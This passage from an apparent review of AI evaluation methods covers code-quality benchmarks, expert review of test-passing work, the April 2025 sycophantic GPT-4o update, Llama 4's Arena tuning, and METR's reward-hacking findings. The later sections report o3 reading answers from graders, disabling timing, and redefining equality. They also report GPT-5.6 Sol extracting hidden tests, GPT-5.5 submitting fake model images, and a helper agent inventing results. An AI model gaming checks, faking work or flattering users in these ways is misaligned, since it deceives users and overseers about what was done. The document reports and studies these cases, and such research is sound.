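The paper's abstract reports a reduction of up to a third in initial erosion and verbosity, but the main text reports up to 62.3% for erosion and 34.8% for verbosity. The table is closer to the main text's figure for erosion, with GPT-5.5's average falling by 57%.

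The agents started with cleaner code when given the prompts, but the code generally still got worse, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved over the course of a problem when its prompt included the list of bad habits. The two prompts also raised the cost of a checkpoint by 12.1% on average.

Repeated feedback had a much stronger effect. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, ran four newer models on 35 of the problems. After each turn that changed its code, an agent received a list of the changed functions with complexity above 6 and a request to simplify them. A control group got equally frequent reminders about code quality, but no measurements. With reminders alone, three models ended with erosion between 0.43 and 0.70, and Claude Haiku 5.5 ended with 0.046. With the measurements, average erosion stayed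 at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint.

So these models could keep complexity below the limit, and a lack of that skill doesn't explain the erosion. But correctness didn't detectably improve, and one analysis suggested it fell slightly when the agents also received feedback on their tests.

Much of the improvement in erosion may also be superficial. Chapados and colleagues took every function that was called only once and moved its code back to where it was called. For the three models with high erosion, only 8–18% of the improvement remained. They caution that this doesn't prove that splitting functions caused the rest of the improvement. The total number of branches did fall by 14–21%, and shorter functions can be easier to read even when the logic is unchanged. Still, erosion is also a proxy, and an agent that receives complexity scores can lower it without making the program much simpler.

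### Models released since mid-2026

Snorkel AI, which helps to fund the benchmark, lists newer models in a leaderboard on its *SlopCode Bench* page. GPT-6 Astra has the best strict rate there, at 16.33% (32 of the 196 checkpoints, compared with 29 for GPT-5.5).

| Model and effort setting | Strict rate | Core rate | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.80% | 66.84% | 0.494 | 0.319 | $1.51 |
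| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.29% | 70.92% | 0.658 | 0.376 | $3.84 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.27% | 72.45% | 0.467 | 0.240 | $7.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.29% | 73.98% | 0.700 | 0.347 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.76% | 71.94% | 0.495 | 0.240 | $4.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.80% | 66.33% | 0.701 | 0.229 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.33% | 69.39% | 0.559 | 0.158 | $3.87 |

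At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra scores below the average for human repositories on verbosity but well above it on erosion. Extra effort made both Astra's and Opus 5.5's code cleaner, but Opus 5.5 passed slightly fewer checkpoints. The leaderboard doesn't list the prompt used for each run and gives averages over whole runs, so it can't show whether newer models' code decays more slowly.

### Whether messy code makes the next change fail

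Erosion matters to a user mainly if it makes later work slower or less reliable. In SlopCodeBench, erosion has almost no correlation with the next checkpoint's pass rate (−0.018) and a weak one with its cost (0.167). The number of lines of code predicts both better (−0.212 and 0.502). Pass rate may be a poor measure of erosion's effect, because so many checkpoints fail for other reasons, but these figures provide little evidence that erosion caused the failures.

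Other benchmarks directly measure correctness at later stages, and most find that it declines sharply. In *EvoCode-Bench*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 13 agents 26 tasks with 5 to 15 rounds each. By the fifth round, the overall pass rate was less than half its level in the first. Most agents scored 22 to 40 points higher on single rounds that started from a correct reference program. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) tested 12 models on sequences drawn from the history of real software and reports that scores fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to 38.03% on continuous ones.

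Some of this decline comes from how EvoCode-Bench calculates its main score, which stops counting at the first failed round. If agents always had an 84% chance of passing the next round, only about half of those that passed the first would also pass rounds two to five (0.84^4 ≈ 0.50), even if their code never became harder to extend.

Benchmarks also differ in how much of the code the agent wrote. *SWE-EVO* (2025) gives agents existing software and has them make the changes for its next release. When Chapados and colleagues used it, complexity feedback changed erosion by only a few thousandths in most cases, because people had written most of the code. *SWE-CI* (2026) is closer to SlopCodeBench, because its agents repeatedly modify a program and score higher if their early decisions make later changes easier. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) compares how 12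 models perform when they get all the requirements at once and when they get a few at a time. It also separates new requests from corrections of unfinished work.

### The same task from two starting points

To isolate the effect of inherited code, researchers need to give an agent the same task twice, once starting from its own code and once from someone else's. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, built 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. They tested five coding systems, each with two models, and ran the second and third tasks in each sequence both on code with the human developers' earlier changes and on code with the agent's own.

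Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the new tasks when they started from their own code. The gap grew to 14.0 points when all the earlier tests also had to pass, as they do in this table:

| Agent's inherited code | Tasks | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
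| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The second row exaggerates the harm, because an inherited failure counts against the next task unless the agent repairs it. But the agents' success rate on the new tasks alone was also 7.6 points lower in these cases. The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed its earlier tests.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the main harm comes from bugs that agents leave behind, rather than from working code that is hard to build on. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task, which looks more like a lack of skill than a shortcut. The agents couldn't see the hidden tests, so they often couldn't tell that something was already broken.

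Code that passed the current tests could still fail later. In one project, an agent had to adapt a scheduling library to a newer version of Python. The developers had added a definition that covered the whole file, while the agent changed only the places that the task required. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Later code from the project's history relied on the developers' definition, so 8 of 10 tests failed with the agent's version. The experiment's design partly explains these failures, because the people who wrote the later code had never worked with the agent's version.

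Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found that agents usually did worse when extending agent-written code than human code, even when the agent-written code had passed its tests. They removed the bodies of some functions from real projects and had an agent write new ones. They kept only the versions that passed the existing tests, then gave the agent a further task that built on either its own version or the human one. Across four models and four sets of tasks, agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 points, and better in three.

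Standard measures of complexity didn't explain the difference. The clearest clue in the code was a change in input checking or error handling, such as returning an empty value where the human version would have reported a problem. When the two versions led to different outcomes, the odds that only the human version had succeeded were 1.83 times as high if there was such a change. Existing tests can easily miss these changes.

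The two studies disagree on whether working agent code is worse to build on, and both have weaknesses. Patel and colleagues excluded cases where the agent's rewritten code already solved the follow-up task, which removed some of the agent's best work. They also ran each condition only once, with older models. Pan and colleagues followed only three changes per project, and the typical human change was 17 lines, so slower damage may not have had time to appear. Neither study measured how hard people found the code to extend. Evidence from companies' own repositories, covered in a later section, comes closer to measuring this.

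### Whether training causes the decay

All these experiments test finished models, so they can't show that training on one-off tests caused the decay. The agents' lack of memory between sessions could contribute, and so could the human code they learned from, which also erodes. A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one on single tasks and the other on sequences of changes, and then have each extend its own code.

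*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, describes two mechanisms that could make the code longer. Reward models trained on human preferences often favour long answers. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, can also lengthen answers, particularly wrong ones. But the studies behind these findings didn't examine code quality, and a long answer doesn't necessarily contain a long program.

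No published study appears to have trained a model on how well its code survives later changes. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, reports that reinforcement learning for fixing reported bugs centres on whether the tests pass, and recommends this as the main reward. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, lists as future work how to decide which early decisions deserve credit for the final state of a large program.

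Training on later changes would also take a lot of compute. If a developer samples eight attempts at a task and follows each through four further changes, the training needs 40 runs instead of eight. This training could also introduce the multi-step reward hacking that Farquhar and colleagues warn about. For example, if the same sequences of requirements recur in training, an agent could earn the reward by building the later features in advance, without learning to write code that is easy to change. Rewarding low erosion would take much less compute, but an agent could earn that reward just by splitting functions.

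## Expert review of work that passed an automatic check

Tests and complexity scores cover only what someone thought to measure. Software maintainers can also judge whether a change solves the problem a user reported, fits the rest of the project, and will make sense to the next programmer. Experts in other fields can judge a research paper or a floor plan in the same way. Their time is expensive, so the studies are small, but an expert's decision to accept or reject work is a better indication of how useful it will be in practice than a test result.

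### Code that passes the tests and fails the review

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, published a study based on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An agent receives a description of a problem and changes the project's code to fix it. An automatic grader then tests the changed code. METR asked the projects' maintainers whether they would accept changes written by five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5).

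Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 of the 500 problems. Two were from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one from Sphinx, a documentation generator, and one from pytest, a testing tool. For each change, they either accepted it or asked for corrections and gave their main reason. METR didn't tell them who or what had written a change, though it acknowledges they could sometimes have guessed from the style.

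Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent when judging good code, so METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted. They accepted only 68% of these. On average, they rated the human changes as about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections probably concerned minor problems.

METR therefore reports each model's result as a share of the human one:

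adjusted rate = (model's acceptance rate) / (acceptance rate for human changes)

In METR's example, a model with an acceptance rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 34/68, or 50%. METR counts a change that failed the automatic grader as a rejection. This could be unfair to the models, because SWE-bench's tests have flaws and may reject good work. To check, METR showed the maintainers 31 changes that had failed, and found a valid solution for only one of the 27 problems they covered.

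On average, the models' scores from the automatic grader were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates (standard error 2.7) and 34.9 points higher than their unadjusted rates. These figures imply that the grader passed about 58% of the models' attempts, while the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. On these averages, the share rejected is about 60% before the adjustment and 40% after it.

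The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the human baseline, which is based on only 47 changes. The true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some human changes that their projects had already adopted. If so, the 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large. Neither problem is large enough to eliminate the gap.

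### Why the maintainers said no

Reviewers rejected some changes for poor code quality, such as wordiness or ignoring the project's conventions. They rejected others for breaking another part of the project or failing to fix the reported problem. The last kind is the most serious, since the tests had passed a change that didn't work. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to such errors.

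The grader passed some changes that didn't work, and it didn't check some qualities that the maintainers care about. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same two weaknesses in rubric-based rewards.

The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed without solving the problem. Claude 4 Opus's changes were hardly more acceptable overall than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its failures were only about code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

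METR also found that the gap between the grader's scores and the maintainers' acceptance rate widened by 9.6 points a year, but this finding is much weaker. Its standard error is 5.5, and when METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the figure fell to 4.1 with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap appeared to narrow. Even if the trend is real, it differs from the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, because the maintainers' acceptance rate was also rising, only more slowly than the grader's scores.

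### How much better prompting might change

METR doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the work. METR thinks it likely that better prompting could fix many of the remaining problems with code quality and project conventions. SlopCodeBench's prompt experiments partly support this, although GPT-5.5's cleaner code passed fewer checkpoints.

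The review also differed from normal work on a project. The maintainers couldn't run the usual automatic checks on a change, so they relied on reading it and on being told that it had passed the grader's tests. METR asked them to ignore whether a change came with new tests, which made the agents' changes easier to accept.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the study's numbers can't be applied to current agents. According to The Decoder, METR researcher Joel Becker said that with AI capabilities doubling every three to six months, even a tenfold gap can close quickly. The study is therefore better evidence about how to read a benchmark score than about what a maintainer could get from an agent after a few rounds of comments.

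### An earlier study of larger changes

METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller study, found that none of the AI-written changes it reviewed were ready to use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human developers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its changes, including four that had passed the tests.

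All four changes lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had missing or poor documentation, three broke formatting or similar rules, and two had other quality problems. One didn't implement the task correctly, even though it had passed the tests. Apart from incorrect implementation, these faults were about as common in changes that passed the tests as in those that failed.

A rejected change can still be useful. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed the automatic check, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original developers had spent on the tasks. These are rough estimates by people who hadn't written the original code.

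The human solutions in this earlier study changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the March 2026 study. Larger changes leave more room for mistakes, but that may not be the only reason for the worse result. This study also counted missing tests as a fault, used METR's own staff as reviewers, and did not have them review human-written changes for comparison. They might have rejected some of those too.

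METR also checked for cheating and excluded several attempts in which the agent had found the human solution online. The agent never saw the tests, so it couldn't have written code for particular ones, and the remaining faults didn't come from exploiting them. Training may still have contributed. METR points out that developers train models on tasks with automatic scores, and asks whether this makes models better at what a program can check than at documentation or readability, but it didn't test this.

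### Research ideas before and after someone carries them out

The maintainers could read the finished code, but someone who reviews a research proposal has to predict how the work will turn out. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested such predictions by having people carry out the proposals.

The ideas came from an earlier study in which experts had rated proposals by human researchers and by an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as bias, factual accuracy and coding. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and gave each a random idea on one of their preferred topics. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got an AI idea, without knowing which. They spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas had come from,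 scored the papers and code.

These are the average scores out of 10 for the same ideas before and after the work:

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

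Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. Stricter reviewing probably doesn't explain this, because it would have lowered both groups' scores. Poor execution of the AI ideas is also an unlikely explanation, because reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for how faithfully the researchers had followed the idea (6.48 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas), and the code was equally good on average.

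The AI ideas ended up scoring below the human ones, but that difference could be chance. It is statistically significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but not if each project counts once. The second calculation is more cautious because reviews of the same project aren't independent. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their early lead, but it doesn't establish that they were worse than the human ones.

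Some of that lead came from proposals that promised expensive human evaluations. One AI proposal planned to have native speakers of several languages judge a model's answers, and a reviewer praised this as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers replaced planned human evaluations in this way for six AI ideas and no human ideas. When Si and colleagues excluded these six, the scores of the AI ideas still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

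A more general reason is that the first reviewers often assumed the method would work. After the experiments, reviewers could see whether it did. They criticised one AI idea for improving little on a simple prompt that asked for empathy, and others for weak comparisons or for needing a lot of computing power. The customers who gave Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot an immediate rating also had to judge it before they could see whether it had helped.

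Ratings given before the projects were carried out were, in most cases, only weakly correlated with ratings given afterwards. For the AI ideas, the excitement ratings before and after were moderately negatively correlated. Training a model to write exciting proposals might therefore not improve the research. Si and colleagues suggest training a reward model on the results of completed projects instead. This would avoid rewarding first impressions, though the reward model would still be a proxy.

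The study covers only 43 projects, one kind of research and a model from 2024, so it can't show how large the difference would be with current systems.

### Agents that carry out the whole project

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) had agents do all of the research, including the experiments, which people had done in Si and colleagues' study. It used the research questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote those papers had already spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agents' work.

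Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and access to powerful processors. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers stepped in only to patch a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite. Most collaborators they surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

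The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In one project, the agent was meant to design a method for detecting when new data differ from the data a model is suited to. It tried and dropped six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could exist. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed it, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agents' first hypotheses had looked reasonable to the authors and resembled their own early ideas, but here too a good start did not lead to a good result.

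Each agent had a reviewer, another copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance. Its objections often matched those of the human authors. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of trying a new approach. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside AI reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Because both papers deserved rejection, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

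Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and work records and found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims that their experiments didn't support. In five cases, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, but the main agent caught each one. Some collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result resembled reward hacking. The task may have encouraged this, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure. Kalai and colleagues argue that exams give models a similar reason to guess.

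As a check, the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. It made many of the same mistakes, but it found suitable real-world data, whereas the first agent had mostly used artificial data instead.

The study covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself beyond human control, which could have affected how they designed the study or read the results. They haven't yet tested Anthropic's stronger models.

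### Whole freelance jobs

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, applied expert review to a much wider range of work. Their benchmark has 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Each includes the client's brief, the files needed for the job, and a version by a professional. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project. Three evaluators compare the AI's version with the professional's, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

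The researchers first tried writing a rubric for each project, but gave this up because work could meet the criteria and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design. This supports the earlier finding that rubrics leave out important qualities, this time with human judgement as the standard.

When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that in the July 2026 results, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) adds that Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the 240 projects. Counting the other 22 as failures would lower its rate to 14.6%, still the highest.

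Some of the increase may come from a better working method. In the newer tests, a second agent played a demanding client, opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the other models had $50.

AI judges were much less useful for deciding whether the finished work was acceptable. According to 新智元, they overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate by a factor of nearly three and Opus 4.8's by about 2.5, which would put both estimates at roughly 20%. They still ranked the models in more or less the right order. In one 3D modelling job, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of its model, which an evaluator could detect only by opening the model. A client who looked at the pictures would have been impressed by work that was useless for the job.

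Most failures in the original tests were easier to see. Mazeika and colleagues sorted them into overlapping groups and found that 45.6% of the AI's submissions were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client asked for eight minutes. Such work doesn't look impressive, so lack of skill is a more natural explanation than successful reward hacking.

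The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but that figure is less reassuring than it seems because agreement is easy when almost everything fails. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of submissions at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex.

The projects are also easier to hand over than many real jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole profession's work.

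### Which explanations these designs can separate

In all these studies, the work went from the model, or from a researcher carrying out an assigned idea, to someone whose task was to examine it. Nobody forwarded an unread report to please a manager, so that doesn't explain the failures the studies found.

METR's reviews are most useful for exposing a weak check, because they show where the tests accepted work that a maintainer wouldn't. They are less useful for explaining why the model produced that work. It might have learned in training that passing tests was enough, lacked the skill to do better, or not known the project's conventions. Giving the model the maintainers' comments and a second attempt would help identify the last case.

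Si and colleagues' random assignment separates the quality of an idea from the skill of the person carrying it out. It also shows that the first ratings favoured the AI ideas too much. But it can't show whether training had taught the model to write appealing proposals or the model couldn't predict which ideas would work.

The records in Kirgis and colleagues' study allow a more direct search for reward hacking, but they suggest poor research judgement instead. However, they cover only the six days of work, not the training before it. A model trained mainly on tasks with automatic scores could become good at engineering without learning to judge research, and its records would show no cheating. To test this, experts would have to grade the same model's work before and after such training.

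Review can also miss faults that appear only in use. METR's maintainers read the changes without running them, and the freelance evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each submission. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs whose results take time to appear, such as raising a website's search ranking. A client can't tell from the finished product alone whether such work was worth paying for.

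## What deployed systems and their users show

Expert reviewers usually see a piece of work once, soon after it is finished. Deployed products stay in use for months and have millions of users, so problems have more chances to appear. But companies rarely publish how they trained a product, so outsiders can connect only a few failures to a particular reward signal. The best-documented case is a ChatGPT update from April 2025.

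### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people and, OpenAI says, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended and changed its standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

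The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

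An invented example shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward is

(1 − w) × main signal + w × user ratings

The candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66 when w is 0.2, but the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68 when w is 0.4. The flattering answer overtakes the candid one when w passes one third, so two changes that each add 0.2 to the weight could pass when tested separately but make the flattering answer win when combined.

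OpenAI's account is plausible, and Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in experiments with simulated users. But neither of OpenAI's two reports compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs data.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the episode, reports that OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to overtraining on short-term feedback. OpenAI's first report, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, did emphasise short-term feedback, but its second is less definite and attributes the problem to a combination of changes. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, because the previous version of the same model behaved better.

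Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' positive reactions. It later called this decision "the wrong call". The user trial was not much of an independent check, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to training.

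OpenAI has since said that it will give more weight to long-term satisfaction and will block a launch over a model's behaviour even when user trials look good. It didn't publish any measure of how many people received worse advice, so the episode is good evidence that the model's behaviour changed but gives little indication of how much harm resulted.

### A Llama model tuned for votes

Other developers have optimised for votes on Chatbot Arena, a site run by LMArena (now called Arena) where visitors compare replies from two anonymous chatbots and vote on them. The site turns these votes into public scores with the same kind of formula that developers use to fit reward models.

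When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, one of them, Maverick, ranked second on LMArena. But Meta had entered an "experimental chat version", and the standard version ranked only 32nd when LMArena added it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

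LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental model tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. When the site adjusted its scores for length and formatting, the model fell from second place to fifth. Surge AI, which sells human feedback to AI developers, gives the example of a user who asked for the time and received bullet points, bold text and emojis instead of an answer.

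The drop from second to 32nd exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models on the site had nearly equal scores. Both rankings also measure voters' preferences. They show that customisation can make a model much more popular, but nobody followed people who used the two versions for real work, so we don't know whether the experimental one was less useful.

Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed uneven quality on services that had not yet set up the models properly. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His remark was about which models Meta submitted, so it doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial about test data.

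Some of Llama 4's bad results had other causes. The testing company Artificial Analysis had wrongly rejected multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". When it began accepting them, the smaller Scout model's overall score rose from 36 to 43. On a test of understanding stories of about 120,000 tokens, Maverick scored 28.1% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. A lack of skill is a better explanation for that gap than tuning for votes.

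### Choosing the best of many private scores

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how developers use the site, drawing on about 2 million votes on 243 models. It found that some companies tested many versions privately before choosing one to release. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Most of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the site, and they disclose that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models was appearing less often than its rivals.

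Researchers tested the effect of choosing among submissions by submitting the same 8-billion-parameter model twice. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference is noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that keeps only its best score benefits from noise. With margins of about 20 points either way, the best of 27 identical models would score roughly 20 points too high on average. If the winner then collected as many new votes as it already had, averaging them in would halve the error to about 10 points.

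Arena similarly estimates that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as more votes arrive. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggested larger gains, but their paper gives about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for 20 versions in another. Arena points out that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. The bias from luck alone therefore seems real but fairly small once a model has been public for a while.

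The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues describe it as an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. Arena says it published its policy in March 2024 and lets any developer submit as many versions as the site has capacity for. If a developer tested more than ten versions at once, Arena has agreed to label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive. Arena also says that open models account for 40.9% of activity on the site, not 8.8% as the paper reports, but the figures differ mostly because the two sides define "open" differently. The paper's 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding models with downloadable weights brings its total to 38.6%.

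New votes can't correct a preference that voters share, such as a liking for heavy formatting. Arena says private testing helps developers find their most popular version, and it regards this as a benefit because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. How much of a benefit this is depends on how well votes predict a model's usefulness in practice. Willison objects that letting companies hide their other scores encourages them to game the ranking. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and infers from Singh and colleagues' findings that such leaderboards measure persuasiveness rather than performance in long, consequential tasks, but it doesn't test this.

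In a more direct test, Singh and colleagues trained models with a fixed budget and varied the share of training data that came from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that Arena-Hard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a judge model instead of human voters. The researchers had already noted that its scores correlate at 98.6% with the site's, but that correlation comes from existing models and might not hold for models trained on Arena data.

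Surge AI checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. This is weak evidence that voters are usually wrong, because Surge AI sells an alternative to such votes and reasonable people often prefer different answers.

### Coding models that exploit their graders

A model that tampers with its grader has clearly not done the task, whereas votes leave room for disagreement about quality. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3, when asked to write a fast version of a calculation, instead searched the grading program for the correct answer and returned that. It also disabled a step needed to time the work properly, so the program appeared to be almost infinitely fast. In another task, o3 changed the meaning of "equal" so that any comparison with the right answer would succeed.

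METR found such behaviour in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a varied set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. o3 did it in every run of one RE-Bench task. METR suggests that o3 found and thought of exploits more easily there because it could see the whole scoring program, but the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the agent software was different.

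Misunderstanding the task doesn't seem to explain these exploits. After o3 had planned one, METR asked ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference. When METR presented a task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned an exploit in 14 of 20 runs, although METR thinks o3 may have recognised the scenario as artificial. METR knew of only one comparable case among people who had attempted its tasks for money.

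METR gives o3 no reward for a high score, so it infers that o3 learned to exploit graders in training and continued to do so in METR's tests. Some runs fit this explanation well, such as those in one programming task where o3 often tried to read stored answers that didn't exist. Jiang and colleagues have since shown in a small model that rewarding visible test passes can teach this kind of cheating. However, METR didn't compare o3 before and after reinforcement learning, so the link to o3's own training remains an inference.

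The cheating was also easy to see. METR says that o3 usually described its exploits openly and that the resulting programs tended to fail in obvious ways. A user who ran one of these high-scoring programs would probably have noticed the problem.

### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

By 2026, exploits had become common enough to spoil a measurement. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

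When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid code in a trial submission to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended mainly on what METR did with such runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
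|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

A hypothetical example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model solves nearly every task of up to eight hours, and on ten longer tasks it cheats six times and fails four times. If cheating counts as failure, the model has solved none of the longer tasks, and its time horizon is a little over eight hours. If cheating counts as success, it has solved 60% of them, so its success rate never falls below half and the estimate lies beyond the longest task. Excluding the six cheating runs removes most of the information about long tasks.

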